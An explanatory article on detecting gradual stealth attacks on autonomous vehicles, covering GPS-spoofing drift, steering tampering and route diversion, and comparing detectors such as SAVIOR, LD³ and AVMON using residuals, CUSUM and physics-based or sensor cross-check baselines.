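# Detecting stealth attacks on autonomous vehicles through gradual changes in driving behaviour

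## How a gradual attack shows in the way a vehicle drives

An autonomous vehicle's computers steer, accelerate and brake using data from cameras, satellite positioning and other sensors. An attacker who tampers with the sensor data, driving commands or software can make the vehicle crash at once. The attacker can also change so little at each moment that every reading looks ordinary while the vehicle drifts out of its lane, gradually closes in on the car in front or leaves its route. To catch a gradual attack, a detector compares the vehicle's driving with a baseline, which is the driving expected in the same conditions without an attack.

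Gradual attacks in published experiments mostly take seconds or minutes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used trials of 13 seconds each. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) replayed, in several of its tests, a recorded attack that takes ten seconds to shift a car's position by two metres. It is also reasonable to look for drift that builds up over many trips, such as a following distance that shrinks a little every week, but researchers have tested this much less.

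### From the sensors to the wheels, and back

Most self-driving systems are a chain of modules. The chain starts with the sensors, which are cameras, radar, LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses), satellite positioning such as GPS, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Localization combines data from several of these to place the vehicle on a detailed map to within centimetres. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians nearby, and prediction estimates where the moving ones will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, control turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and actuators carry them out. Some newer vehicles replace much of the chain between the sensors and control with a single neural network that turns camera images into a planned path.

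A sensor error does harm only if it carries through the later modules and changes how the vehicle drives. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on modular systems and identified the conditions under which errors pass from one module to the next. One of their cases is a fake LiDAR object that makes a car brake unnecessarily. Current equipment struggles to fake an obstacle within about five metres of the car, so faking a moving object further away is more practical. If the fake object persists over many frames, the tracking software accepts it, the prediction module extends its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes hard. Other errors disappear before they reach the planner, for instance because data from unaffected sensors outweigh the false reading. The vehicle's motion is therefore a good place to look for the errors that matter, although some of the time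 for reacting has passed when they appear there.

The chain is also a loop, because the wheels move the car, the sensors measure the new position, and the controller corrects again. This feedback normally keeps the car in its lane, but it can also hide an attack.

If a car is in the middle of its lane and an attacker makes the localization module report a position 40 cm too far to the right, the controller steers left until the reported position is back in the middle. By then the real car is 40 cm to the left. If x is the true offset from the lane centre and e is the injected error, the module reports m = x + e. The controller drives m to zero, so x settles at −e. Controllers make these corrections at a high rate (100 times a second in Baidu's Apollo system), so if e grows slowly, m stays close to zero and a log of reported positions looks like accurate lane keeping.

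Shen and colleagues tried this on a test chassis the size of a real car, in a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a parking lot. When it received false positions and had no defence, the chassis ended up 2.59 metres off centre at 4 metres per second, past the lane line at 1.75 metres. They had to stop it by remote control before it hit the kerb.

To solve this, Shen and colleagues add a camera that measures the distance to the painted lines, which gives x directly. Subtracting x from the reported position m leaves the injected error, e = m − x, however well the controller has hidden it. The camera is an independent reference because the attacked signal cannot influence its measurement. This assumes that the attacker does not also target lane detection. They left out simultaneous attacks on localization and lane detection, which they judged hard to carry out.

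### Measurements, commands and decisions

In the lane example, the drift appears in the measurements, as the readings from two sensors slowly diverge. It can also appear in the control commands, or in driving decisions about the gap to the vehicle ahead, speed, lane position, braking and route.

Nguyen and colleagues attacked the steering commands of small self-driving cars by altering the values after the neural network had computed them. This caused a consistent steering bias, while processing time and frame rate stayed close to normal. The cars drove at one to two metres per second and the attack began abruptly five seconds into each trial, so the study is evidence about where to look for an attack, but there is little in it about how visible a gradual one would be.

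Comparing commands with what the actuator reports may not be enough to detect an attack. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, describes a pump in a water treatment testbed that kept running when commanded to switch off, while reporting that it was off. The reports matched the commands, but the acidity of the water revealed the attack. The equivalent in a vehicle would be a steering actuator that reports the commanded angle while the car turns at another.

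A vehicle can make wrong driving decisions even when its sensors and controller work correctly. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used images on the back of a vehicle ahead to lead a camera-based car away from its intended route. In simulation, the car reached the attacker's destination in 34 of 39 cases, and the method aims to keep it driving smoothly and within the traffic rules. The camera correctly recorded what was in front of it, and the controller followed the path it received. A check against a driving profile (a baseline learned from recorded driving decisions) would probably miss the attack if the profile covered only smoothness, speed and braking. A comparison with the planned route should detect it at the first junction where the car leaves that route.

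### Residual, drift and stealth

For any quantity, a detector works on the residual, which is the observed value minus the value the baseline predicts. If the baseline predicts the car will be 2 cm right of the lane centre and the camera measures 10 cm, the residual is 8 cm. Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and predictions are imperfect, so detection depends on the pattern they form over time.

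*Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2019) distinguishes abrupt changes, extra noise, constant offsets and gradual drift. The invented series below gives a car's lateral residual in centimetres, once per second, in three situations. The car's ordinary readings stay within 3 cm of zero.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
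|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 2 | −3 | 1 | 41 | 38 | 42 | 39 | 40 | 25 |
| Random noise | 12 | −15 | 9 | −11 | 14 | −8 | 10 | −11 | 0 |
| Slow ramp | 6 | 8 | 17 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 36 | 39 | 22.5 |

The jump and the ramp end in nearly the same place. An alarm for any change of more than 30 cm between two readings catches the jump at second 4 but never catches the ramp, however far the car drifts, because the ramp's largest step is 9 cm. An alarm for any residual above 30 cm catches the ramp, but only at second 7. Averages show the ramp more clearly because noise cancels out over many readings and the ramp does not. Detectors for slow attacks therefore accumulate evidence over time, often with a running total known as CUSUM.

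Drift is a gradual, persistent change in the residual, as opposed to a sudden jump or random noise. It can have causes other than an attack. A stealth attack causes harm while keeping the monitored signals within their normal range, and drift is a common way to do this. Whether an attack is stealthy depends on which signals the monitor covers. A monitor that checks only the reported position would miss the false position on the test chassis, but one that also has the lane camera would easily detect it.

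Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) argue in *SAVIOR* that even the best baseline leaves an attacker some room. Vehicles need sensors because wind, road surface and imperfect models prevent engineers from predicting a vehicle's motion exactly from its commands, and the detector has to tolerate that uncertainty. An attacker can hide a small deviation inside the tolerated range and let its effects build up. Urbina and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows the detector and always stays under its threshold (the value above which it raises an alarm), and they measure how much damage that attacker can still do.

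### Measuring a detector

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often the detector raises an alarm without an attack, and it means little without a unit, such as per sample or per trip. The lane-camera detector can compare positions 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per sample would therefore give about 720 alarms in an hour of normal driving, while 1 per cent per trip would give about one alarm in a hundred trips.

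For a night drive of about 25 km, Shen and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 100 per cent over 98 attacked road segments and no false alarms over the same segments without an attack. This is a good result, but the sample is small and every attacked segment replayed the same recorded attack. If the segments count as independent, zero alarms in 98 segments is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent per segment.

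Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. It has to be short compared with the time the vehicle takes to reach the harm limit, the deviation at which it becomes unsafe. Akowuah and Kong, in *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, call the last moment when an alarm is still useful the detection deadline and consider a later alarm as bad as none. If the harm limit for the car in the table is 50 cm, the ramp reaches it at around second 10, so an alarm at second 7 leaves about three seconds to respond.

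Detection delay measured in seconds can be misleading, though. In one of the lane-camera tests, the false GPS signal had been present for about 35 seconds before the car's computed position began to move much. The delay from the first false signal was therefore long, but the deviation at the alarm was only 0.36 metres. For this kind of comparison, Shen and colleagues report the deviation at detection. It averaged less than 0.5 metres across their daytime recordings, and a car on the highway touched the lane line at 0.7 metres. Two highway cases came close to that line because the position moved so fast between checks.

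### What software checks miss, and what an alarm leaves open

Vehicles already use authentication to confirm that a message came from the right component, and memory protection to stop one program from overwriting another. Quinonez and colleagues point out that neither defence helps when the false signal enters through the sensor, for instance as sound waves that disturb an accelerometer. The accelerometer then sends a wrong value in a valid message.

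File checks also miss some attacks. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, compute digital fingerprints of the perception software to find unauthorized changes, and run a separate detector for abnormal behaviour. The fingerprints can reveal a modified neural network but not a false lane line projected onto the road, because the projection leaves every file intact. Nguyen and colleagues also tested such projections, which shifted steering strongly while computing load and frame rate stayed near normal. Flooding or delaying the system greatly reduced the frame rate but often changed steering little. A monitor of computer performance would therefore catch the delays but miss the projected lines.

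An attacker who is already inside the vehicle's software might switch the behaviour monitor off or feed it false data. Quinonez and colleagues therefore want the monitor to run in a protected part of the system, such as the operating system's kernel or the firmware, and they assume the attacker cannot change that part.

An alarm shows only that the driving differs from the baseline. An ageing sensor can drift much as an attacked one does, and bad weather or a pothole can push residuals past the threshold without an attack. Treating every deviation as an attack is dangerous. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle ahead that brakes unexpectedly. If the following car mistakes the sudden change in its data for an attack and discards that data, it may fail to brake.

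## Deciding which deviations the detector must catch

Every car strays from the centre of its lane because of wind, curves and imperfect control, usually without harm. The designer of a detector therefore has to start with the harm to be prevented, then work out which signals an attacker could alter to cause it, which signals would still be trustworthy, and how much time would be left to respond.

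*Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes a detector that flags only attacks that could push a system out of a set of safe states. It checks how fast the system is approaching the edge of that set. For a car, the safe set might be every position with all four wheels inside the lane. An attacker could then move the car around within the lane without raising an alarm, so where the designer draws the edge largely determines which deviations go undetected.

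### Harm limits for four kinds of deviation

Lateral drift is the easiest deviation to quantify. A car of width w in the middle of a straight lane of width W has (W − w)/2 of room on each side. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) calculates how large a car's position error can be on American roads before the car may leave its lane. For a full-size car 1.94 m wide, the limit is 0.80 m on freeways with 3.6-metre lanes. It is only 0.42 m on local roads, because the lanes are narrower and a long car takes up more width in a tight bend. These limits apply to the error in the computed position, but the controller turns that error into a real offset of the same size, so they also serve as harm limits.

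How far a car can drift before it causes harm depends on the road, and the harm may start beyond the lane line. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) proposes a tighter limit at a line between two traffic lanes than at the outermost line of a highway, where there may be room to spare. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), the GPS-spoofing study known as FusionRipper, uses several limits. On a narrow local road, the car touches the lane line after drifting 0.295 m, leaves the pavement at 0.895 m and is in the oncoming lane at 2.405 m. On a highway, it leaves the pavement at 1.945 m. For their later lane-camera study, Shen and colleagues measured the lanes in their recordings and raised the limit for leaving the pavement on a local road to 1.3 m. A detector should therefore take its limit from a map of the road the car is on.

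A ten-metre gap is ample in a queue but far too short at motorway speed, so a fixed limit on following distance does not work. A more useful measure is the braking needed to avoid a crash. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash. If a car closes at speed u on a vehicle d metres ahead, and that vehicle holds its speed, the car needs a deceleration of u²/(2d). At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is 1.25 m/s² from 40 m away and the full 5 m/s² from 10 m away.

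An attack that shortens the gap to the vehicle ahead, as some attacks on adaptive cruise control do, may cause no harm for many kilometres, until that vehicle brakes and it is too late for an alarm. It is therefore safer to set the harm limit at the minimum following distance. The regulation, as reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, requires the system to keep this distance and to restore it without harsh braking after another car cuts in. A car can also follow badly at a normal average distance, for instance by amplifying every change in the speed of the vehicle ahead. The regulation calls this string instability, and a detector that measures only the average gap would miss it.

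Biased commands cause harm through the motion they produce. If a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m travels at 25 m/s with its front wheels 0.1 degrees away from straight, it will move 0.8 m sideways in about two seconds unless something corrects it. Normally the lane-keeping controller does, and only a small offset remains. The size of a command therefore doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) defines a series of commands as unsafe only in combination with the state of the vehicle. For example, an acceleration that is harmless on an empty road is hazardous close behind another car.

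A car can keep perfectly to its lane while following a changed route, as Sun and colleagues intended for the cars they diverted. The harm limit here is the junction where the actual route leaves the planned one. The FusionRipper paper cites work by Zeng and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that false GPS signals could also stealthily divert a car to a destination of the attacker's choice. Narain and colleagues later found the same weakness in navigation that combines GPS with inertial sensors.

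Navigation tolerates much larger position errors than lane keeping does. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) allows a lateral error of 0.72 m for staying in the lane, 1.77 m for identifying which lane the car is in, and 3.57 m for identifying which road it is on. A detector that used the navigation limit would therefore let a car drift well out of its lane without raising an alarm.

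### Signals to suspect and signals to trust

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of driving agents that learn by trial and error, lists the places where an attacker can interfere: the car's surroundings, its sensor data, the commands to its actuators and the reward signal during training. A detector that learns its baseline from the car's own driving may miss an attack on the reward signal, because the car drives wrongly from its first day and the baseline includes the fault.

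The designer needs at least one independent reference for each harm. A camera that measures the distance to the lane lines can check GPS, but the fused position cannot, because GPS is one of its inputs. For following distance, the reference could be a second sensor that measures the gap by other means. For steering commands, it could be the rotation measured by the inertial unit. For the route, it could be a protected copy of the original plan, together with a record of turns that does not depend on GPS.

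No reference is completely reliable. In the FusionRipper paper, Shen and colleagues recommend lane detection as a cross-check, but note that lane lines can be worn or incomplete, that cars leave their lanes for legitimate reasons, and that other researchers have attacked lane detection itself. When the camera and localization disagree, the detector can establish that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

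The time available also has to come from a trusted signal. Many safety monitors estimate how long a system has before it becomes unsafe from its current state and rate of change. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) tested this estimate in three attack scenarios. When the monitor used the falsified state, the system appeared to be moving away from danger while it was approaching it. Likewise, a car with a false position keeps reporting an offset near zero as it approaches the lane line.

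### How much time there is

A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.8 m on each side. If it drifts at 0.05 m/s, it reaches the line after 16 seconds, but the detector cannot use all of that time because the car also needs time to stop. Stopping from 25 m/s takes 6.25 seconds at 4 m/s², which Shen and colleagues give as the maximum deceleration that Baidu's Apollo system allows. If the drift continues while the car brakes, it adds about 0.31 m, so the alarm has to come before the car is about 0.49 m off centre.

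In general, to be useful, an alarm must sound by the time the deviation reaches H − u × (v/a), where H is the harm limit, u is the drift speed, v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. The table shows this deviation for the same car, the same car with a faster drift, and a full-size car on a local road with the harm limit from Reid and colleagues.

| Situation | Harm limit | Drift speed | Time to limit | Stopping time | Latest alarm |
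|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s, slow drift | 0.80 m | 0.05 m/s | 16 s | 6.25 s | 0.49 m, after 9.75 s |
| 25 m/s, faster drift | 0.80 m | 0.10 m/s | 8 s | 6.25 s | 0.18 m, after 1.75 s |
| Local road, 10 m/s | 0.42 m | 0.05 m/s | 8.4 s | 2.5 s | 0.30 m, after 5.9 s |

Doubling the drift speed cuts the time left for detection by more than four fifths, because the car reaches the line in half the time but takes just as long to stop. At drift speeds above about 0.13 m/s, the car in the first row crosses the line before it stops, even if the alarm is immediate, so it also has to stop using the attacked signal to steer.

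These figures are generous because they assume that the car starts in the exact centre of the lane and that braking begins the moment the alarm sounds. If the car is already 0.2 m towards the line when the attack starts, the detector has 5.75 seconds instead of 9.75.

### When a small position error grows

The worked example assumes a steady drift, but FusionRipper found accelerating drift in a system that many engineers expected to resist false GPS signals.

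Shen and colleagues studied the localization software in Apollo, which fuses GPS, LiDAR and inertial data. The software weights each source by its estimated uncertainty, and a separate test limits the influence of readings that are too far from the current estimate. In normal use, the software's error is about 5 cm. A false GPS position should have little effect on the estimate, because the LiDAR data keeps correcting it.

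The researchers took a four-minute recording of a real drive in California and searched for the largest deviation that false GPS positions could cause within ten seconds. This deviation stayed below the 0.895 m needed to leave a local road in 76 per cent of the ten-second windows, but passed two metres in 14 per cent. On an artificial drive with noise-free sensors, the largest deviation never exceeded 0.076 m, so the weakness came from ordinary sensor noise and imprecise LiDAR matching.

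In the bad windows, the LiDAR position was uncertain and the software relied more heavily on GPS. The deviation then grew exponentially until the estimate was so far off that the software rejected the correct LiDAR readings as outliers. The authors call this the take-over effect.

They then tested a full attack on six recorded drives, four on local roads and two on highways. When the attack could last up to two minutes, it produced a deviation large enough to leave the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts on every drive, and one large enough to reach the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 per cent. On average it succeeded in less than 35 seconds.

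Those rates are for the attack settings that worked best on each drive. With settings chosen from other drives, the averages were 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the oncoming lane, which are probably better estimates of what an attacker could achieve. The researchers did not attack a real autonomous vehicle, but they ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software they could obtain, so the results do not show whether other companies' cars have the same weakness.

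Exponential growth in the deviation leaves much less time to raise an alarm than constant drift does. Suppose the deviation doubles every two seconds (an invented rate) and keeps doubling while the car brakes from 25 m/s. To stop within the 0.8 m limit, the car would need an alarm at about 9 cm instead of the 49 cm for constant drift, which is uncomfortably close to the software's normal error of 5 cm. A designer who measures the drift speed early in an attack and assumes it will stay constant will set the alarm to trigger far too late.

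### Brief interference at critical moments

An attacker can also wait until a small disturbance is enough to cause a collision. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, tested this on a simulated freeway, where a car travelling at 16 m/s had to overtake six slower ones within 25 seconds. The attack aimed to cause a side collision by adding a limited disturbance to the steering during lane changes and overtaking.

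The researchers compared three designs. One was a modular system, and another was an end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. In the third, which they call feature-fused, the network receives a few processed values, such as speed and deviation from the path. Without an attack, all three completed 30 test runs without a collision.

Under attack, the modular system coped well with small disturbances but badly with large ones. The end-to-end system withstood large disturbances better, but was less precise under small ones and in normal driving. The feature-fused system stayed stable until disturbances reached a certain size, then deteriorated sharply. *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, an earlier paper by the same group (Wu, Zhou and colleagues), had found the modular system more resilient than the end-to-end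 one. The newer comparison supports that finding only for small disturbances.

Even the more resilient end-to-end system's driving score fell by 84 per cent under the strongest disturbance, and it reliably collided with the first car it tried to overtake. These results come from one simulated freeway scenario, so the ranking may not hold on other roads. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that modules outside the learned model also affect an attack's outcome, which is another reason not to judge a car by its architecture alone.

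Interference with camera images can be just as sparse. In simulations for *AD$^2$* (2026), disturbing the images twice a second was enough to destabilise end-to-end systems that issued 20 commands a second. A system with an added safety controller was less affected, but it drove so cautiously that, even under normal conditions, it completed only 74 per cent of its route before time ran out.

A detector designed for slow drift may miss a brief attack. If it averages the lateral residual over ten seconds, a half-metre deviation lasting one second raises the average by only 5 cm, the same as a harmless constant offset of 5 cm. Shortening the window helps, but *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) found that short windows catch fewer of the hidden attacks than long ones, although they react faster.

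It makes sense to run a fast check beside the slow one, with a tighter limit during overtaking, when the nearest danger may be the car alongside rather than the lane line. Wu and colleagues built a similar detector, which compares the car's motion with a simple model of how it should move and switches on an extra steering correction when the two disagree. This correction reduced the modular system's deviation from its path under attack by up to 78 per cent.

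## Baselines from vehicle physics and independent sensors

A detector can get a baseline without data on how a particular car usually drives. It can calculate where the car should be from its speed and steering, or measure the car's position with a second sensor. For lane keeping, a second sensor has worked much better on recordings of real roads, but the best-tested version needs painted lines. The calculated baseline works anywhere but is less accurate.

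### Predicting motion from steering and acceleration

The usual physical baseline for a car is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slips sideways. Quinonez and colleagues used it in their SAVIOR detector, taking their version from *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design* by Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues.

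| What the equation gives | Equation |
|---|---|
| Direction of travel | β = arctan[ lr / (lf + lr) × tan δ ] |
| Change in position along the x-axis | dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β) |
| Change in position along the y-axis | dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β) |
| Change in heading | dψ/dt = (v / lr) sin β |
| Change in speed | dv/dt = a |

Here x and y are the position of the car's centre of mass, v is its speed and ψ is its heading, measured from the x-axis. The two inputs are the steering angle δ, measured from the car's heading, and the acceleration a. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear wheels are lf and lr, which add up to the wheelbase. β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction its centre of mass moves, which differ slightly in a turn. d/dt means the rate of change over time.

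Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and its centre of mass in the middle drives at 10 m/s with its front wheels turned 2 degrees to the left. Then β is about 1 degree and the car turns by about 7 degrees per second. The model predicts that the car will be 0.80 m to the left of its original line after one second and 2.83 m after two. If the wheels are really at 2.2 degrees, the car will be at 0.88 m and 3.11 m. A steering error of 0.2 degrees therefore puts the predicted position off by 8 cm after one second and 28 cm after two, so a detector can only predict a short way ahead before it needs a new measurement.

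*A Survey of Vehicle Dynamics Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) covers models ranging from simple geometric ones to ones that treat the left and right wheels separately or let the body move in many directions. The more detailed models can include tyre forces, but they need more computing and more knowledge of the car and the road. Kong and colleagues measured the forecast errors of a kinematic and a dynamic model on experimental data, then built their controller on the simple kinematic one.

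### Fitting the model and computing residuals

No car follows the equations exactly, so engineers first fit them to the commands U and the measured motion Y recorded on normal trips. A program tries different parameter values P, computes the motion H(P, U) that the model predicts for the same commands, and keeps the values that minimise the sum of (H(P, U) − Y)² over all the samples. If a car consistently turns 5 per cent less than the equations predict, a coefficient on the turning rate will be about 0.95.

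Quinonez and colleagues prefer a physics-based model to a neural network, which might learn motions that no real vehicle can make. An alarm is also easier to interpret when each equation describes a known physical relationship.

While the vehicle is moving, a Kalman filter combines the model with the measurements in a repeating cycle:

1. It uses the last estimate and the current commands to predict the next state.
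2. It subtracts the prediction from the new measurement, which gives the residual.
3. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement and starts again.

The Kalman gain is the fraction of the distance from the prediction to the measurement that the filter moves its estimate. The gain is close to 1 when the sensor is precise and the model is poor, and close to 0 when the sensor is imprecise and the model is good. With a gain of 0.25, a filter that predicts an offset of 2 cm and receives a measurement of 10 cm moves its estimate to 4 cm. SAVIOR uses an extended Kalman filter, which replaces nonlinear equations with straight-line approximations around the current estimate.

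A false position produces a residual because the model also receives the steering commands. If the attacker's signal makes the controller steer left, the model predicts a move to the left, while the false position still puts the car in the middle of the lane. Detection fails if the attacker controls every signal. Quinonez and colleagues assume that at least one combination of sensors and actuators can still reveal the attack.

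The correction step also helps a slow attacker. If the gain stays at 0.25 and the false position moves another 1 cm away from the predicted one at every step, each correction pulls the estimate a quarter of the way towards the false position. The residual therefore settles at 4 cm (the step divided by the gain), even when the false position is metres from the true one. A filter that also adjusts its estimate of the car's heading can follow the false position even more closely.

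### From linear invariants to SAVIOR

In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) used a baseline they called a control invariant, which is a relationship between commands and motion that holds as long as the vehicle works normally. They modelled the vehicle's physical properties, its control algorithm and the laws of physics together, and added the resulting check to the vehicle's control program. They applied it to eleven vehicles, including drones and ground rovers, and it detected attacks on sensors, actuator signals and control parameters with very little computation.

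Their invariants are linear, which means that each new value is a sum of old values and commands, each multiplied by a fixed number. With steps of a tenth of a second, for example, the new position is the old position plus 0.1 times the speed, and the new speed is the old speed plus 0.1 times the acceleration. This is accurate for driving in a straight line but less so for turning, because the effect of a steering angle depends on speed. A steering angle of 2 degrees turns a car twice as fast at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s.

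SAVIOR replaced the linear equations with nonlinear ones, and Quinonez and colleagues compared it with their own version of the earlier linear method. On a drone flying between several target points, the linear method had visibly larger prediction errors, especially when the target changed. When both detectors were set to catch almost every attack on the drone, SAVIOR's false-alarm rate was below 2 per cent and the linear method's was around 40 per cent. The paper gives no unit for these rates, so they can't be converted into alarms per trip. The ranking was similar on a ground vehicle.

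SAVIOR used a nonlinear model and also accumulated errors differently from the linear method. The linear method summed errors over separate three-second windows, resetting to zero after each, while SAVIOR kept a continuous running total (CUSUM). The detection results therefore show that SAVIOR as a whole was better, but not how much of the improvement came from its model.

In the test closest to driving, a model rally car used a camera to follow a line. After 3.6 seconds, the researchers replaced the camera image so that the line appeared to jump by 0.5 m. The car steered away from the real line, and SAVIOR raised an alarm 0.1 seconds after the attack began. But half a metre is a very large, sudden jump for a model car, so the test provides little evidence about how well SAVIOR detects gradual drift.

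### Comparing the car's position with the lane lines

LD³, the lane-camera detector from Shen and colleagues, compares the localization module's position with the camera's measurement and uses no model of the car's motion. It converts the module's map position into an offset from the nearest lane centre. For the camera, it subtracts the distance to the left line from half the lane width, or makes the equivalent calculation with the right line. In a 3.5 m lane, a car whose centre is 1.35 m from the left line is 1.75 − 1.35 = 0.40 m left of the lane centre.

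Real lane markings are messier than this, especially where a lane splits or merges and the camera misses one of the lines. LD³ therefore takes the lane width from the map and uses whichever line is nearer, since a wrongly detected line tends to be further away. If it finds neither line, it reuses the last offset. LD³ feeds the difference between the two offsets to CUSUM.

The researchers compare the camera with the fused position rather than raw GPS for two reasons. GPS is much noisier, and FusionRipper's attacker can't predict where the fused position will become vulnerable, so the attacker can't arrange for this to happen where there are no lane lines.

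The camera is an independent check on the fused position only if that position doesn't already depend on the lane lines the camera detects. LiDAR might create that dependence because it can see lane paint, which reflects more laser light than the road does. Researchers tested this by erasing the lines from recorded LiDAR data and, separately, moving them by half a lane. The average position error of Apollo's LiDAR software hardly changed: 6.4 cm with the original lines, 6.5 cm without them and 6.3 cm with them moved. Its estimate of its own uncertainty changed more, with a correlation of 0.64 between the estimates from the original lines and the moved lines. Apollo uses that estimate to weight its sensors, so the camera is largely but not completely independent of the fused position.

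### LD³'s results on recorded drives

The main test used four recorded drives from the public KAIST dataset. Shen and colleagues started simulated attacks at successive moments in each drive, which gave 562 attack traces, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways. The drives' average speeds ranged from 9.5 to 26.3 m/s, and 170 of the traces had snow on the road. Without a defence, more than 98 per cent of the attacks on each drive succeeded.

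The camera and the fused position always agreed to within 0.6 m in normal driving but moved much further apart under attack. LD³ detected all 562 attacks and raised no false alarms, and the average deviation at detection was below 0.5 m on every drive.

This is strong evidence that lane lines can be used to detect FusionRipper, but the 562 traces are not independent tests, because they come from only four drives and many share the same road, light and markings. The researchers also chose the detector's settings on the same recordings, so another drive with worn paint or a worse camera might have produced false alarms.

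The recordings also probably make an attack easier to detect than it would be in a moving car. No car was responding to the false position, so the researchers assumed that each error in the fused position would cause an equal real offset in the opposite direction, and added this offset to the camera data. When the fused position moved 0.35 m to the right, the camera offset moved 0.35 m to the left, and the residual grew to about 0.7 m. In a real car, once the controller has responded, the reported position is back in the middle of the lane. The same real offset would then leave a residual of only 0.35 m, so the car would have to drift further before triggering the alarm.

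Two other tests included a working controller. In a simulator, LD³ detected the attack in all ten runs in each of four road scenarios, without false alarms in normal driving. On the full-size test chassis, which was moving at 4 m/s, the alarm came when the chassis was 0.07 m off centre. However, both tests used the recorded ten-second attack, so the false position could move faster than the chassis could follow. The chassis test also took lane-line positions from the map and the unaltered localization data instead of a camera. It therefore tested the comparison and the car's response, but not the camera or a slow attack.

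### Why SAVIOR did badly on the same task

On the KAIST recordings, SAVIOR did only slightly better than random guessing. Shen and colleagues found that the error of SAVIOR's bicycle model averaged 1.076 m within one second on a local-road drive with many bends. A car on a narrow urban road can leave its lane after drifting less than half a metre, so the model's ordinary error was more than twice the deviation it needed to detect, and no threshold could separate the two.

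The model has no terms for tyre friction, air resistance or banked roads. Kong and colleagues measured a much smaller error, 0.33 m within 0.8 seconds, at up to about 50 km/h. The KAIST drive was slower on average, so speed is unlikely to explain the difference, and the bends are a more likely cause.

Slow drift would be hard to predict even with a much better model. A car travelling at 25 m/s and drifting sideways at 0.05 m/s points about 0.11 degrees away from the lane direction. A slight slope across the road or a small error in the steering angle can easily have the same effect.

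The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to SAVIOR. The KAIST data doesn't include steering and throttle commands, so Shen and colleagues reconstructed them by playing the recordings through Apollo. SAVIOR also did poorly when they repeated the test with a much cruder attack on another dataset, which included the original commands. But SAVIOR checked raw GPS, while LD³ checked the much steadier fused position, so some of the gap may come from GPS noise. In the conference version of the paper, Shen and colleagues say only that they suspect the motion model caused the poor results.

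### Correcting the model's errors with AVMON

*AVMON* (Abdo, Malek and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Kalman filter but reduces its prediction error in two ways. Before the vehicle drives, an optimisation program searches for the filter settings that best fit recorded trips. A small neural network then learns to predict the filter's remaining error, which AVMON subtracts from the residual. A final step checks whether the remaining residual has really changed or has only been briefly disturbed.

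The table shows the position error, in metres, as they added each part.

| Prediction method | Closed-loop track, average | Closed-loop track, maximum | Straight track, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 1.77 | 8.92 | 0.08 |
| With optimised settings | 1.06 | 6.46 | 0.042 |
| With learned correction as well | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

Almost all of the improvement is in the turns, where the plain filter was worst. These numbers also support Shen and colleagues' explanation for SAVIOR's failure, since the plain filter was fairly accurate on a straight track but off by metres on a curved one.

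The researchers then added false offsets to a ground vehicle's position. SAVIOR detected only offsets larger than 5 m, while AVMON also detected offsets below 1 m. The researchers don't report how far below, so it isn't clear that AVMON would catch the half-metre drift that takes a car out of a narrow lane. The tests used a simulator, a small remote-controlled car and a drone, not a full-size car on a public road.

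Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that the learned correction may become less accurate in conditions missing from its training data. If it was trained only on summer driving, for example, the residuals could be larger on icy roads even without an attack.

### Comparing two sensors in Shared Reality

*Shared Reality* (Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues, 2021) keeps SAVIOR's model unchanged and adds a cross-check between sensors. Two of SAVIOR's developers worked on it and acknowledge that small, persistent changes can evade their earlier detector.

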